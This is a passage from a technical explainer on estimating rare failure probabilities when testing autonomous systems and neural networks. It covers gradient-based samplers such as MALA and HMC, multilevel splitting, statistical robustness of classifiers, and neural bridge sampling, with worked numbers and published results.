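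Here $\gamma$ is the friction and $dB$ is a tiny random kick. MALA comes from the first-order version, which has no momentum. Momentum can carry a chain through a shallow dip between two failure modes, but a deep one will still stop it. Some programs leave out the accept-or-reject step, which saves computing but adds a small error to the samples that depends on the step size. *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer* (2025) gives two reasons for leaving it out: the correction can take a lot of computing, and rejections can slow the chain.

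### Where the gradients come from

The gradient of the log target has two parts. The part from the input density is easy to compute because the tester wrote down the formula for $f$. The other part comes from the score and depends on how the simulated run responds to each input.

Rerunning the simulation with each input slightly changed can give this second part, but it takes 93 runs for 92 inputs. *Automatic differentiation* takes much less computation. The program records every operation in a run and applies the chain rule backwards from the score, which gives all the slopes at once. This requires a *differentiable simulator*, written so that the software can differentiate each operation, including the controller's. If the controller uses a camera, the program that draws the images must be differentiable too.

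For this reason, Dawson and colleagues could not use an off-the-shelf driving simulator for RADIUM and wrote their own simulator and renderer. Computing gradients increased the time per run from 0.70 to 1.72 seconds for simulated highway driving and from 0.39 to 1.83 seconds for a drone among moving obstacles, but by only 9 per cent for a robot grasping objects.

When the simulator is a black box, a tester can train a *surrogate*, a faster approximation, and differentiate that. *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026) does this for a nuclear cooling simulator, and computing the surrogate's gradients requires no further runs of the simulator. In *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Cheng and Doostan (2025) run MALA on a fast model, test some of the resulting inputs on a slow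 one, and correct the estimate with importance weights. This works poorly when the fast model classifies a failure as safe, because the sampler will seldom choose that input, and when it does, the weight may be enormous. Cheng and Doostan mostly studied failure probabilities between 1 and 5 per cent, where a few hundred runs of the slow model would reveal such a mismatch, but that many runs wouldn't reveal it at one in a million.

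### Where gradients mislead

*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) reports that the sudden change when objects meet produces wrong gradients, and that the gradient of the contact force is zero before they meet. A score based on the force of a car crash would therefore give a sampler no guidance until the cars touched, whereas the distance between them has a nonzero gradient from the start. A judge that grades harmfulness in steps of 0.25 creates the same problem, since a tiny change in the input almost never changes the grade. Where the gradient of the log target is zero, MALA becomes a random walk that still spends computation on gradients at each step.

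Gradients can fail in long simulations. *Ostrich* (2026) compares physics engines on a task in which a wheeled robot must drive through contact with a box to reach a target. One engine's gradients became infinite or undefined in runs longer than about two seconds, and optimising the wheel commands with that engine succeeded in 2 of 25 trials. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, finds substantial evidence that gradient-free optimisation can beat gradient-based optimisation even on problems where the simulator computes its gradients correctly.

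### Random walk against MALA

Dawson and Fan compared the two samplers on the same tasks. Their method alternates between sampling failures and sampling designs that avoid them, so each sampler had to search for both.

| Task | Inputs that can cause failure | Design parameters | Rounds × steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 6 seekers and 10 hiders | 100 | 60 | 100 × 10 |
| Search, 12 seekers and 20 hiders | 200 | 120 | 100 × 10 |
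| Drone formation in wind, 5 drones | 1,280 | 30 | 50 × 5 |
| Drone formation in wind, 10 drones | 1,280 | 100 | 50 × 5 |
| Power grid, 14 nodes | 20 | 32 | 100 × 10 |
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 80 | 98 | 100 × 10 |
| Jet avoiding the ground | 5 | about 1,800 | 100 × 5 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 7 | about 1,200 | 10 × 10 |

The experiments used 5 chains in each space for the drones and 10 for the other tasks. Two baselines had the same sample budget. One optimised the design against random inputs, and the other alternated between gradient descent on the design and gradient ascent on the failures.

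The abstract reports that differentiable simulation gives solutions with "up to 10x lower cost" and needs "up to 2x fewer iterations" than gradient-free techniques. Both figures describe the designs. After each round, Dawson and Fan tested the best design on 100 fixed random inputs and plotted its cost, over four repetitions. MALA's designs improved much faster on the search and power-grid tasks, and its lead was greater in the larger versions. Dawson and Fan contradict themselves on drone formation, saying that the samplers performed similarly and then listing it among the tasks where gradients gave a clear advantage.

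These results are weaker evidence about finding failures. Dawson and Fan also checked whether the sampled failures predicted how badly the finished design would do on 100,000 random inputs. Both baselines missed a long tail of failures in the formation and power-grid tasks, while Dawson and Fan's method predicted the worst cases accurately with either sampler. On this test the benefit came from sampling, with no visible gain from gradients.

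Halving the number of iterations also doesn't save time, because gradients typically made a run with the same number of iterations take two to three times as long. The shorter run would therefore take between the same time and one and a half times as long as a run without gradients. Gradients can save time only on the larger problems, or by reaching a cost that the random walk never reaches.

RADIUM repeats the two headline figures and extends the comparison to 12 environments, six of which include a camera in the control loop. The environments have few uncertain inputs, from 4 for grasping to 30 for an intersection, but the policies have between 64,000 and 266,000 parameters. Dawson and colleagues added a black-box baseline that uses reinforcement learning to learn how to cause collisions, and measured each repaired policy's failure rate on 1,000 random inputs. Without cameras, the gradient-based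 methods had lower failure rates and costs. With cameras, gradient-based adversarial training did no better than the black-box baseline, possibly because the renderer's gradients become erratic when one object hides another. Both versions of RADIUM did well on the camera tasks, and the MALA version was better on only some of them. Dawson and colleagues credit MALA's accept-or-reject step, which can reject the huge steps that a bad gradient produces.

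However, only the gradient version of RADIUM finished with rounds of plain gradient descent, which lower the cost without sampling anything. Some of its advantage in this comparison may come from those rounds.

Random-walk Metropolis is also a weak opponent. Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, had earlier estimated failure probabilities with HMC, and developed a gradient-free version because engineers often can't get gradients. They use the *preconditioned Crank–Nicolson* algorithm, which for standard normal inputs proposes

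$$x' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,x + \beta\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh draw from the input distribution and $\beta$ sets the step size. Shrinking $x$ first keeps the proposal at a typical distance from the centre. On the 92-input normal target this accepts every proposal, which is better than MALA, without any gradient. MALA's advantage there came entirely from the free part of the gradient, the part from the input density. The plain version of the algorithm does struggle when failures lie far out or in several modes, so Eshra and Papakonstantinou first run a separate search to find starting points. They compared it only with other gradient-free methods. A test of MALA against this algorithm on the robot tasks would show better what a differentiable simulator is worth.

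### What the convergence theorem promises

Dawson and Fan also give a theoretical reason to prefer gradients, based on earlier work by Yi-An Ma and colleagues. Let $L$ be the *smoothness constant* of the cost, the most that its gradient can change per unit of distance. Let $m$ be the least downward curvature of the log input density outside a ball of radius $R$. If $m > L$, then MALA with a suitable step size needs at most on the order of

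$$d^2 \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

steps in each round, where $d$ is the larger of the number of inputs and the number of design parameters. The error $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the samples and the target give to any event.

The proof requires the input density to bend the log target downwards more strongly than the cost can bend it upwards, which is a very demanding condition. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has curvature $1/\sigma^2$ everywhere, so no ball is needed. When the condition holds for normal inputs, the log target bends downwards everywhere and has a single peak. The theorem therefore covers normal inputs only when the target has one mode, but a main reason for sampling was to find several failure modes.

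MALA can work without this condition. In the side-wind target, the slope of the penalty jumps from 5 to 0 at the threshold, so no finite $L$ exists, but MALA handles the target easily because the corner bends downwards. The power-grid cost has similar corners, with a slope of 100 once a voltage or power limit is broken, so the theorem doesn't cover one of the tasks where gradients helped most.

For inputs that are not normally distributed, the radius $R$ matters, because the full bound contains a factor of $e^{40LR^2}$ that the short version leaves out. In the smaller search task, 50 points that define the hiders' paths are spread uniformly over an arena of 3.2 by 2 metres. The input density is therefore flat, and the ball of radius $R$ has to contain the whole flat region, whose corners are about 13 metres from its centre in 100 dimensions. Even with $L = 0.01$, the factor is about $e^{71}$.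 $R^2$ grows in proportion to the number of hiders, so the full bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Dawson and Fan's experiments are much better evidence here than the theorem. The experiments used far fewer steps than the number in the theorem. For the drones, $d^2$ is about 1.6 million before any constants, and the chains took five steps per round. There is also no matching result for random-walk Metropolis, so the theorem can't show that gradients are faster. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that smoothness is hard to verify and fails for rigid contact.

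### Sampling whole failure trajectories

Delecki and colleagues used HMC, in its No-U-Turn version, to sample entire sequences of disturbances. Their normal penalty on the distance to failure gives the gradient a slope to follow through safe runs. They tested three systems:

- a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright against random torques for five seconds
- a car with a rule-based controller, approaching a pedestrian whom it detects through noisy sensors
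- a lunar lander with noisy instruments and a neural-network policy, which fails if it lands faster than 6 metres per second

The experiment compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with naive Monte Carlo and with Particle Gibbs, a gradient-free MCMC method that keeps a population of partial trajectories. Each HMC chain drew 1,000 samples, and the table gives the share that were failures.

| System | HMC chains | HMC | Particle Gibbs | Naive Monte Carlo |
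|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car and pedestrian | 20 | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 30 | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

An HMC sample took between 11 and 29 times as long as a Monte Carlo run, but HMC still found failures faster. Delecki and colleagues report 8.0 failures per second on the pendulum, against 1.2 for Monte Carlo, and 0.41 against 0.17 on the lander. HMC's advantage on the pendulum may be larger than these rates suggest, because the paper's other figures for Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs in two minutes with 0.3 per cent failing, give only about 0.25 failures per second.

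HMC also found kinds of failure that the other methods missed. In some, the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. In the lander's most likely failure, the altimeter first read slightly too low and then much too high, which kept the lander from increasing its thrust at the critical moment.

HMC's proportions of each failure mode are less trustworthy. Monte Carlo failures follow the failure distribution exactly, and on the pendulum their average log-likelihood was −18.4, compared with −24.7 for HMC. That gap is much too large to be chance with about 30 Monte Carlo failures. HMC's falls to one side averaged −17.4 and to the other −28.1, which implies that about two thirds of its failures were on the less likely side. Each chain probably stayed on the side where it started, so the number of chains on each side determined that side's share of the failures. Pooling the chains equally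 covered both sides, but it doesn't show how common each mode is.

Parashar, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Bayesian Inference for Testing of Autonomous Systems*, used second-order Langevin dynamics for inputs with constraints, such as obstacles that must lie on a racetrack. They trained a classifier $g$ to recognise the track, and after each step moved the obstacle back with

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{g(x)\,\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert^2}$$

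until it was inside. For reference paths, which are long sequences, they trained a network to compress each path into four numbers and sampled those instead. The controllers themselves were conventional planners and formulas.

| Share of samples that failed | Random | Random, moved onto track | First-order Langevin | Second-order Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a reference path | 53% | – | 43% | 75% |
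| Two obstacles, semicircular track | 17% | 25% | 40% | 44% |
| Two obstacles, racing controller | 6% | 11.6% | 8.1% | 10% |

Gradients without momentum did worse than random sampling in the first task. In the last task, placing obstacles at random and then moving them onto the track produced the most failures and covered more of the track than either Langevin method. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to the small search area and the lack of true gradients for that controller. None of these failures was rare, and the comparison did not include a gradient-free Markov chain. The sampler has no accept-or-reject step to correct for moving points onto the track, so the failures it finds are not a sample from the failure distribution.

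### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Gradient-Informed Monte Carlo Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2025) provides the most direct recent comparison. It tests random-walk Metropolis, MALA and HMC on the same search for spacecraft trajectories that satisfy a set of constraints. The random walk met the constraints in 17.34 per cent of samples and MALA in 63.01 per cent. HMC came in between, probably because each step takes more computation, which left it with fewer iterations. The gradient methods were better overall even after accounting for their extra computation. This is encouraging for failure search, which also looks for small regions in a large space, but spacecraft motion is smooth and has none of the collisions that make gradients unreliable. A follow-up, *Transfer Learning of Multiobjective Indirect Low-Thrust Trajectories Using Diffusion Models*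 (2026), reports that basic MALA does badly when inputs have very different scales, because a single step size has to suit them all.

*Fail2Progress* (2025) generates simulated scenes that resemble a robot's past failures. In its tests, gradients helped most when the method also kept the samples from clustering. Plain gradient search matched the conditions of the past failures in 90.4 per cent of cases, barely more than the 89.7 per cent for rejection sampling, which draws at random and keeps what fits. Gradient search also produced less varied actions, with a standard deviation of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.52 for rejection sampling. *Stein variational inference*, which moves a group of samples along the gradient while pushing them apart, matched the conditions in 96.2 per cent of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.67 metres.

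*Exploiting Gradients in Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) compares methods by the compute their simulations used and by how many numbers the simulator returned. Methods that used gradients did better on compute but always did worse when judged by the count of numbers. A run with 92 inputs returns one score and a gradient of 92 slopes, which are less useful than 92 more scores would be. But automatic differentiation can often produce all the slopes with the compute of a few runs, so using gradients can still save compute overall.

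## How can a very small failure probability be estimated in stages?

A Markov chain can collect failures, but it doesn't measure how likely they are. *Multilevel splitting* estimates the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities, each of which takes only a modest number of runs to measure. The idea goes back to Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper. Reliability engineers call it *subset simulation*, the name Siu-Kui Au and James Beck gave their version in 2001.

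Take a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, where the last level is the failure threshold $\gamma$. A run that reaches $L_2$ must also have reached $L_1$, so the chance of reaching $L_2$ is the chance of reaching $L_1$ times the chance of going on from there. Repeating this up to the threshold gives

$$p = \Pr[s(X) \ge L_1] \times \prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr[s(X) \ge L_k \mid s(X) \ge L_{k-1}].$$

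In the side-wind example, one wind in ten exceeds 1.28, and one in ten of those exceeds 2.33. The next two levels, 3.09 and 3.72, are each exceeded by a tenth of the winds above the previous level. Of the winds beyond 3.72, 31.7 per cent exceed 4, so the probability of exceeding 4 is $0.1^4 \times 0.317 = 3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, which is correct. Each factor is the probability of an event that isn't rare. But in a real problem we don't know where to put the levels, and we need samples from the input distribution above each one.

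### The adaptive algorithm

The usual algorithm chooses the levels as it runs and uses MCMC to generate the samples. It maintains a population of $N$ samples, of which a fixed fraction $\rho$, often 0.1, survives each level.

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and run the system on each.
2. Rank the samples by score and set the next level so that the top fraction $\rho$ lies above it. If that level is at or beyond the threshold, go to step 6.
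3. Discard the samples below the level, and multiply the running estimate (which starts at 1) by the fraction that survived.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are $N$ samples again.
5. Move each copy with several MCMC steps that target the input distribution, rejecting any proposal that scores below the level. Return to step 2.
6. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of samples that reach the threshold.

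Every chain in step 5 starts from a survivor, so it needs no slope to guide it to the region being sampled and only has to spread out within it. The failures left at the end are approximately a sample from the failure distribution.

Splitting can work without MCMC for systems that evolve over time. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) describes a random process that restarts from the point where it reached a level and continues with fresh noise. Researchers have adapted splitting to language models' partly written responses in much the same way, and also to their prompts.

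### A probability of one in a million

Suppose that $p$ is $10^{-6}$ and each level keeps a tenth of the samples, so there are six levels. With 1,000 samples, the first population takes 1,000 runs. Each sample then makes ten moves between one level and the next, and each move takes one run. The five transitions therefore add 50,000 runs, for a total of 51,000.

If the moves mixed perfectly, every population would consist of 1,000 independent draws, and each surviving fraction would have a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.009$. Multiplying independent estimates adds their relative variances, as long as these are small, so

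$$\text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{6 \times 0.009} \approx 0.23.$$

Naive Monte Carlo with 51,000 runs would find an average of 0.05 failures, and 95 per cent of such tests would find none. It would need about 18.5 million runs to reduce the error to 23 per cent.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) explains that, for a given number of levels, the error is smallest when the same fraction of samples passes each level. The relative variance is about $2{,}000/N$ with two stages of $10^{-3}$, but about $100{,}000/N$ with stages of $10^{-1}$ and $10^{-5}$, because the second stage is still a rare-event problem. The best fraction depends on how much computing the moves take. If every sample moves at every level, a fraction of about 0.2 gives the most precision for the computing used, and 0.1 needs only about 10 per cent more computing for the same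 precision.

### What the theory guarantees

Most of the exact results are for an ideal algorithm that can replace each discarded sample with an independent draw from above the current level. Bréhier and colleagues analysed a version that discards the $k$ lowest of $n$ samples in each round. They proved that its estimate is unbiased for any $n$ and $k$, and that for large $n$ the best choice is to discard one sample at a time. The relative error is then about

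$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln p}{n}}.$$

At $p = 10^{-6}$, 256 samples give an error of 23 per cent. The algorithm discards a sample about 3,500 times, so at ten moves per replacement it needs about 36,000 runs, fewer than the 51,000 above. However, almost all of those runs have to happen one after another, while the six-level version can move its 1,000 samples in parallel.

The number of draws needed grows slowly as failures get rarer. For a relative error $\epsilon$, the ideal algorithm needs about $[(\ln p)^2 - \ln p]/\epsilon^2$ draws. For an error of 10 per cent, that is about 20,000 draws at $p = 10^{-6}$ and 79,000 at $10^{-12}$. Naive Monte Carlo would need $10^8$ and $10^{14}$.

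Bréhier and colleagues note that MCMC moves, unlike independent draws, add bias and leave the samples correlated, and that both effects vanish as the number of moves grows. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for a large population and under mild conditions, choosing the levels adaptively is as precise as fixing them in advance at the best places. Their variance formula has two parts. One is the ideal variance, which no choice of moves can reduce. The other measures how much a sample's chance of eventually failing still depends on where it was before it moved. Cérou, del Moral and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for rare event estimation*, report results close to the ideal on digital watermarking problems, so the ideal can be a realistic guide.

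### When samples get stuck or scores mislead

Without moves, the 1,000 samples in the six-level example would be copies of 100 originals after the first level, about ten after the second, and about one after the third. No sample could then progress any further. A few short moves only delay this. The samples stay clustered around a few ancestors, and if none of these is on a route to failure, the estimate will be too low or zero. Occasionally a population contains an ancestor unusually well placed to reach failure, and the estimate is far too high. The average over many repetitions can therefore be right even when nearly every estimate is too low.

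A misleading score can have the same effect even when mixing is perfect above each level on the side where most samples are. Suppose the side-wind system also fails below −4, but without warning, so the score equals the wind down to −4 and jumps to 5 below that. The true failure probability is $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$. The first level, at about 1.28, discards every wind between −4 and 1.28. Only about one initial population of 1,000 in 32 contains a wind below −4. The other 31 give estimates of about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, half the true value. In the one that does, the sample below −4 survives every level, its share of the population grows about tenfold each time, and the estimate comes out near $10^{-3}$, about 16 times the true value. A tester who repeats the whole procedure five times has an 85 per cent chance of missing the second failure mode every time, and the close agreement among the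 five estimates would be falsely reassuring.

If the score measures the distance to the nearer threshold instead, splitting handles both modes well. The first population has winds on both sides, so no sample has to cross the gap in the middle, as a single Markov chain would to reach both. The share on each side is still rough, because with 100 survivors it typically shifts by about five percentage points per level.

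A score can also be too slow to compute for every move. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2023) replaces it with a faster approximation that has a known error bound. The method raises the level only as far as the approximation's accuracy allows, then uses importance sampling to relate the result to the true score.

### How often noise fools a classifier

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought multilevel splitting to neural networks. Earlier work on verifying classifiers had mostly looked for *adversarial examples*, small changes to an image that make the network change its answer, or tried to prove that none exist. Webb and colleagues measured how much of the space around an image consists of them. Let $z_i(x)$ be the network's logit for class $i$ and let $c$ be the class it gives the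 original image. The score is

$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x),$$

and the network fails when this reaches zero, because another class has then caught up. For the input distribution, they added uniform random noise of at most $\epsilon$ to every pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The failure probability is then the fraction of this small box around the image in which the label changes. Later papers call this *statistical robustness*, as opposed to *adversarial robustness*, which concerns the worst possible change.

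In this application, the true probability may be zero, in which case the algorithm would keep raising its level forever without reaching the threshold. The running estimate can only fall, so Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm when the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report zero.

Experiments compared splitting with naive Monte Carlo on four datasets, including MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR datasets, which contain small colour photographs.

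| Data | Network | Naive runs per estimate | Time, naive | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of car trajectories | small, 6 inputs | 10¹⁰ | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 × 10⁹ | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, about 2 million parameters | 5 × 10⁶ | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The car network predicts whether two cars will collide, and it is small enough for formal verification. Of 500 properties it should satisfy, verification had found counterexamples to 172 and proved the other 328. Splitting estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328 and found a counterexample to each of the 172. Naive Monte Carlo missed the eight with the rarest failures, even with ten billion runs. Where Monte Carlo produced a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely.

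The timings overstate the advantage of splitting for more common failures, since naive Monte Carlo doesn't need ten billion runs to measure those. Splitting used 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample, or about 10 million runs of the network per level. At a probability of $10^{-6}$, it needs 50 million runs in total, and naive Monte Carlo could match splitting's ideal precision with about 190 million. Naive Monte Carlo therefore needs less than four times as many runs as splitting at this probability, but about 12,000 times as many at $10^{-10}$.

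On the image networks, the estimates also matched naive Monte Carlo wherever it was feasible. This is a fairly weak check for CIFAR-100, because five million runs keep the relative error within 10 per cent only for probabilities above about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. For rarer failures, the evidence is that the estimates stabilised as the number of moves increased. MNIST needed about 250 moves per level for acceptable accuracy, and CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions, needed more. In theory, a higher survival fraction should reduce the variance, but on the car network, fractions of 0.25 and 0.5 gave more biased estimates of rare failures than 0.1. Higher fractions require more levels, so small errors from imperfect moves have more chances to build up.

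Webb and colleagues also followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training designed to make it provably robust to noise of up to 0.1 per pixel. The failure probability fell for noise of 0.2, but for noise of 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds. A test that only recorded whether an adversarial example exists would probably have missed this, because its result is the same whether a network fails once in a hundred times or once in a billion.

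The measure is much less informative about deliberate attacks. A simple classifier might add up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image with equal weights, and an attacker might be able to change the label by shifting every pixel by half the permitted amount. Random noise would have to shift the pixels just as far on average, in the same direction, which has a probability below $10^{-140}$. The classifier would therefore look essentially perfect under random noise, even though it is easy to attack. Webb and colleagues used a minimum of $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, in the training experiment, so they would have reported a probability of zero here. They acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

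A simpler measure of robustness to noise is the average error of the predicted probabilities, which *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) plots against the size of the noise. An average like this needs few samples, but a failure that happens once in a million runs barely affects it.

### Certifying a network with two samples

A much smaller population may be enough if the only question is whether a failure probability is acceptably low. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) let the user set a critical probability $p_c$. Their algorithm discards only the lowest-scoring sample in each round. If no level has reached the failure threshold after $m$ rounds, the failure probability appears to be below $p_c$ and the algorithm certifies the network.

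In the ideal case, the number of discards before failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean $-N\ln p$, so the tester can calculate how large $m$ must be. With two samples and $p_c = 10^{-30}$, a network whose failure probability is exactly $p_c$ would last about 138 rounds on average. Setting $m$ to 167 keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it to 1 per cent. At 50 moves per round, that is about 8,000 runs of the network. Webb and colleagues' algorithm would take about 29 million with 1,000 samples and 1,000 moves. With only two samples, however, an estimate of a probability near $10^{-30}$ would often be off by a factor of a thousand.

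The 1 per cent guarantee holds only if the moves are good enough, and a test on aircraft software casts some doubt on whether they are. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and 45 small neural networks approximate its table of decisions. Tit and colleagues checked five properties of each network, with $p_c = 10^{-50}$, and compared the results with those of an exact verifier.

| | Verifier: certified | Verifier: not certified | Verifier: no answer |
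|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling: certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Sampling: not certified | 0 | 103 | 4 |

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine false certificates to a critical probability that was not low enough. This would mean the failures fill less than $10^{-50}$ of the input region. The networks have only five inputs, so such a failure region would span about one ten-billionth of each input's range on average, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can resolve. It seems more likely that the two samples got stuck in places where the score was high but not quite high enough. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so repeating the test did not expose the problem.

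On MNIST, sampling certified 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the noise level, and took about a second per case. An incomplete verifier, which gives proofs but can fail to prove true properties, certified 22 to 82 per cent. The cases that only sampling certified include some where the network is robust but hard to verify and others where it has rare adversarial examples. Sampling also scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where it needed about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image at $p_c = 10^{-15}$.

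### Adding gradients between the stages

Both of these methods treat the network as a black box, although its gradients are easy to compute. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use them to make better moves. To give the gradients a slope, the method replaces the hard levels with tempering. It raises the rate $\beta$ of an exponential penalty on the distance to failure, $V(x) = \max(0, -s(x))$, in stages from zero to infinity. The product becomes

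$$p = \prod_{k} \mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}\!\left[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(X)}\right],$$

where each average is over the input distribution with the penalty at rate $\beta_k$, and each change of rate is small enough to measure.

They compared HMC and MALA moves with random-walk moves in the same algorithm, and with Webb and colleagues' original method, counting each gradient as two runs. On a linear model with a known answer, gradients helped only slightly at $p = 10^{-6}$, and the difference vanished with enough runs. At $10^{-12}$, the gradient methods were clearly better. On MNIST, the original method needed at least 500 moves per level to match HMC's average estimate with ten. With fewer moves, its estimate was too low, which fits the expected effect of poor mixing. On a ResNet18 network for ImageNet, the original method gave an estimate of zero even with large populations and many moves.

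Part of the improvement in that last result must come from the smooth penalty and better random proposals, because the new algorithm's random walk also used no gradients and still produced estimates for ResNet18. Those estimates varied more than the ones from HMC and MALA. MALA did about as well as HMC throughout, and slightly better on MNIST.

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, chose where to sample more directly, by using an adversarial attack. The method works only as well as the attack does and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

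### Learning the score

A classifier's logits provide a natural score, but many systems have nothing comparable. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn a score from examples. A neural network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers so that failures and normal cases lie in different regions. A formula they call a ruler then scores new inputs by how close they lie to the failures, and splitting proceeds as usual. They test the method on MNIST and on attacks against a language model.

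On 100 MNIST images, naive Monte Carlo with a million runs per image estimated the average failure probability at 0.403 per cent. The five best score functions gave estimates between 0.402 and 0.403 per cent, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.964 per cent, 2.4 times too high. It used settings from earlier work, and Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the error to a threshold so loose that it counted safe inputs as failures. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a badly calibrated score more than any weakness of splitting itself.

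It also provides little evidence about rare failures. Measuring a failure probability of 0.4 per cent to within 10 per cent takes only about 25,000 naive runs. The encoder and the best rulers need labelled failures to learn from, and the researchers selected the rulers by checking them against naive Monte Carlo on other images. Neither the labelled failures nor that check would be available for a system that has never failed in testing.

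SCARCE has a guarantee that holds at whatever level the tester stops. If the estimated fractions are not too high on average, then with 95 per cent confidence the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of reaching that level. For a single level, this follows because a quantity that is never negative and averages $p$ can't exceed $20p$ more than 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee protects against false alarms, but it allows any underestimate, even zero, and a population that is stuck or misses a failure mode produces an underestimate.

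## How can gradients be used without distorting the estimate?

The most direct way to use gradients is to draw ordinary inputs and move each one in the direction that raises the score until the system fails on it. This finds failures quickly, but it changes how much probability each sample represents. If moving the inputs concentrates many of them in a small region, failures there will look more common than they are.

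### How a push changes probability

Suppose that a push moves each input $x$ to $y = x + \tau\,\nabla s(x)$. As long as no two inputs land on the same point, the moved samples have density

$$q(y) = \frac{f(x)}{\left|\det\!\left(I + \tau\,\nabla^2 s(x)\right)\right|}.$$

The determinant measures how much the push stretches or squeezes a small volume around $x$. A tester who knew $q$ could correct each sample with the importance weight $f(y)/q(y)$. But the determinant contains the *Hessian* $\nabla^2 s$, a table of second derivatives that shows how each slope changes with each input. For 92 inputs, the table has 8,464 entries. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) judge that the Hessian takes far too much computation for simulations that have many inputs or unfold over time.

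In the side-wind example, the score has the same slope everywhere, so a push moves every wind by the same amount without changing the spacing between them. Suppose instead that each push moved every wind halfway to 8. Winds one unit apart would end up half a unit apart, which doubles the density. A tester who left out this factor would get estimates that are, on average, twice the true value. If the same thing happened to each of 92 inputs, the estimates would be too high by a factor of $2^{92}$, or about $5 \times 10^{27}$.

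Sinha and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which even the Hessian doesn't help. Both inputs are standard normal, the score is the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $x_2$, and the threshold is 3. Failures fill two corners of the plane, where $x_2 \geq 3$ and either $x_1 \geq 3$ or $x_1 \leq -3$. Their total probability is $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$. A push along the gradient raises only the smaller of $|x_1|$ and $x_2$ until the two are equal, so the samples collapse onto the two lines where $x_2 = |x_1|$, although failures are spread over the corners.

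Away from those lines, the second derivatives are all zero, so the determinant is 1 and the formula implies no distortion. All the squeezing happens at the lines, where the second derivatives don't exist.

HMC uses gradients without this problem. It simulates motion by alternately changing the momentum by an amount that depends only on position, and the position by an amount that depends only on momentum. Each change slides points past one another like cards in a deck, which leaves the volume they occupy unchanged, so no Hessian is needed. Sinha and colleagues' method, *neural bridge sampling*, runs HMC in stages to estimate the failure probability.

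### A ladder of tilted densities

Neural bridge sampling replaces the hard levels of multilevel splitting with the exponential penalty described earlier, and raises its rate $\beta_k$ in stages:

$$\rho_k(x) = f(x)\,e^{-\beta_k \max(0,\;\gamma - s(x))}, \qquad \beta_0 = 0.$$

The first density is the input distribution, and the later ones tilt further and further towards failure. In VentureBeat's *AI researchers devise failure detection method for safety-critical machine learning*, Aman Sinha calls this sequence a "ladder toward the failure regions". Let $Z_k$ be the normalising constant, or area, of $\rho_k$. Since $Z_0 = 1$ and a share $p/Z_K$ of the last density consists of failures,

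$$p = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0} \times \frac{Z_2}{Z_1} \times \dots \times \frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}} \times \Pr\nolimits_K[\text{failure}].$$

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and run the system on each.
2. Choose the next penalty rate.
3. Resample: pick $N$ copies at random, in proportion to $\rho_{k+1}/\rho_k$, so that inputs near failure get more copies.
4. Move each copy with $T$ steps of HMC that target the new density.
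5. Estimate $Z_{k+1}/Z_k$ from the samples at both rates.
6. Return to step 2 until a chosen share of the samples are failures, then multiply the estimated ratios by that share.

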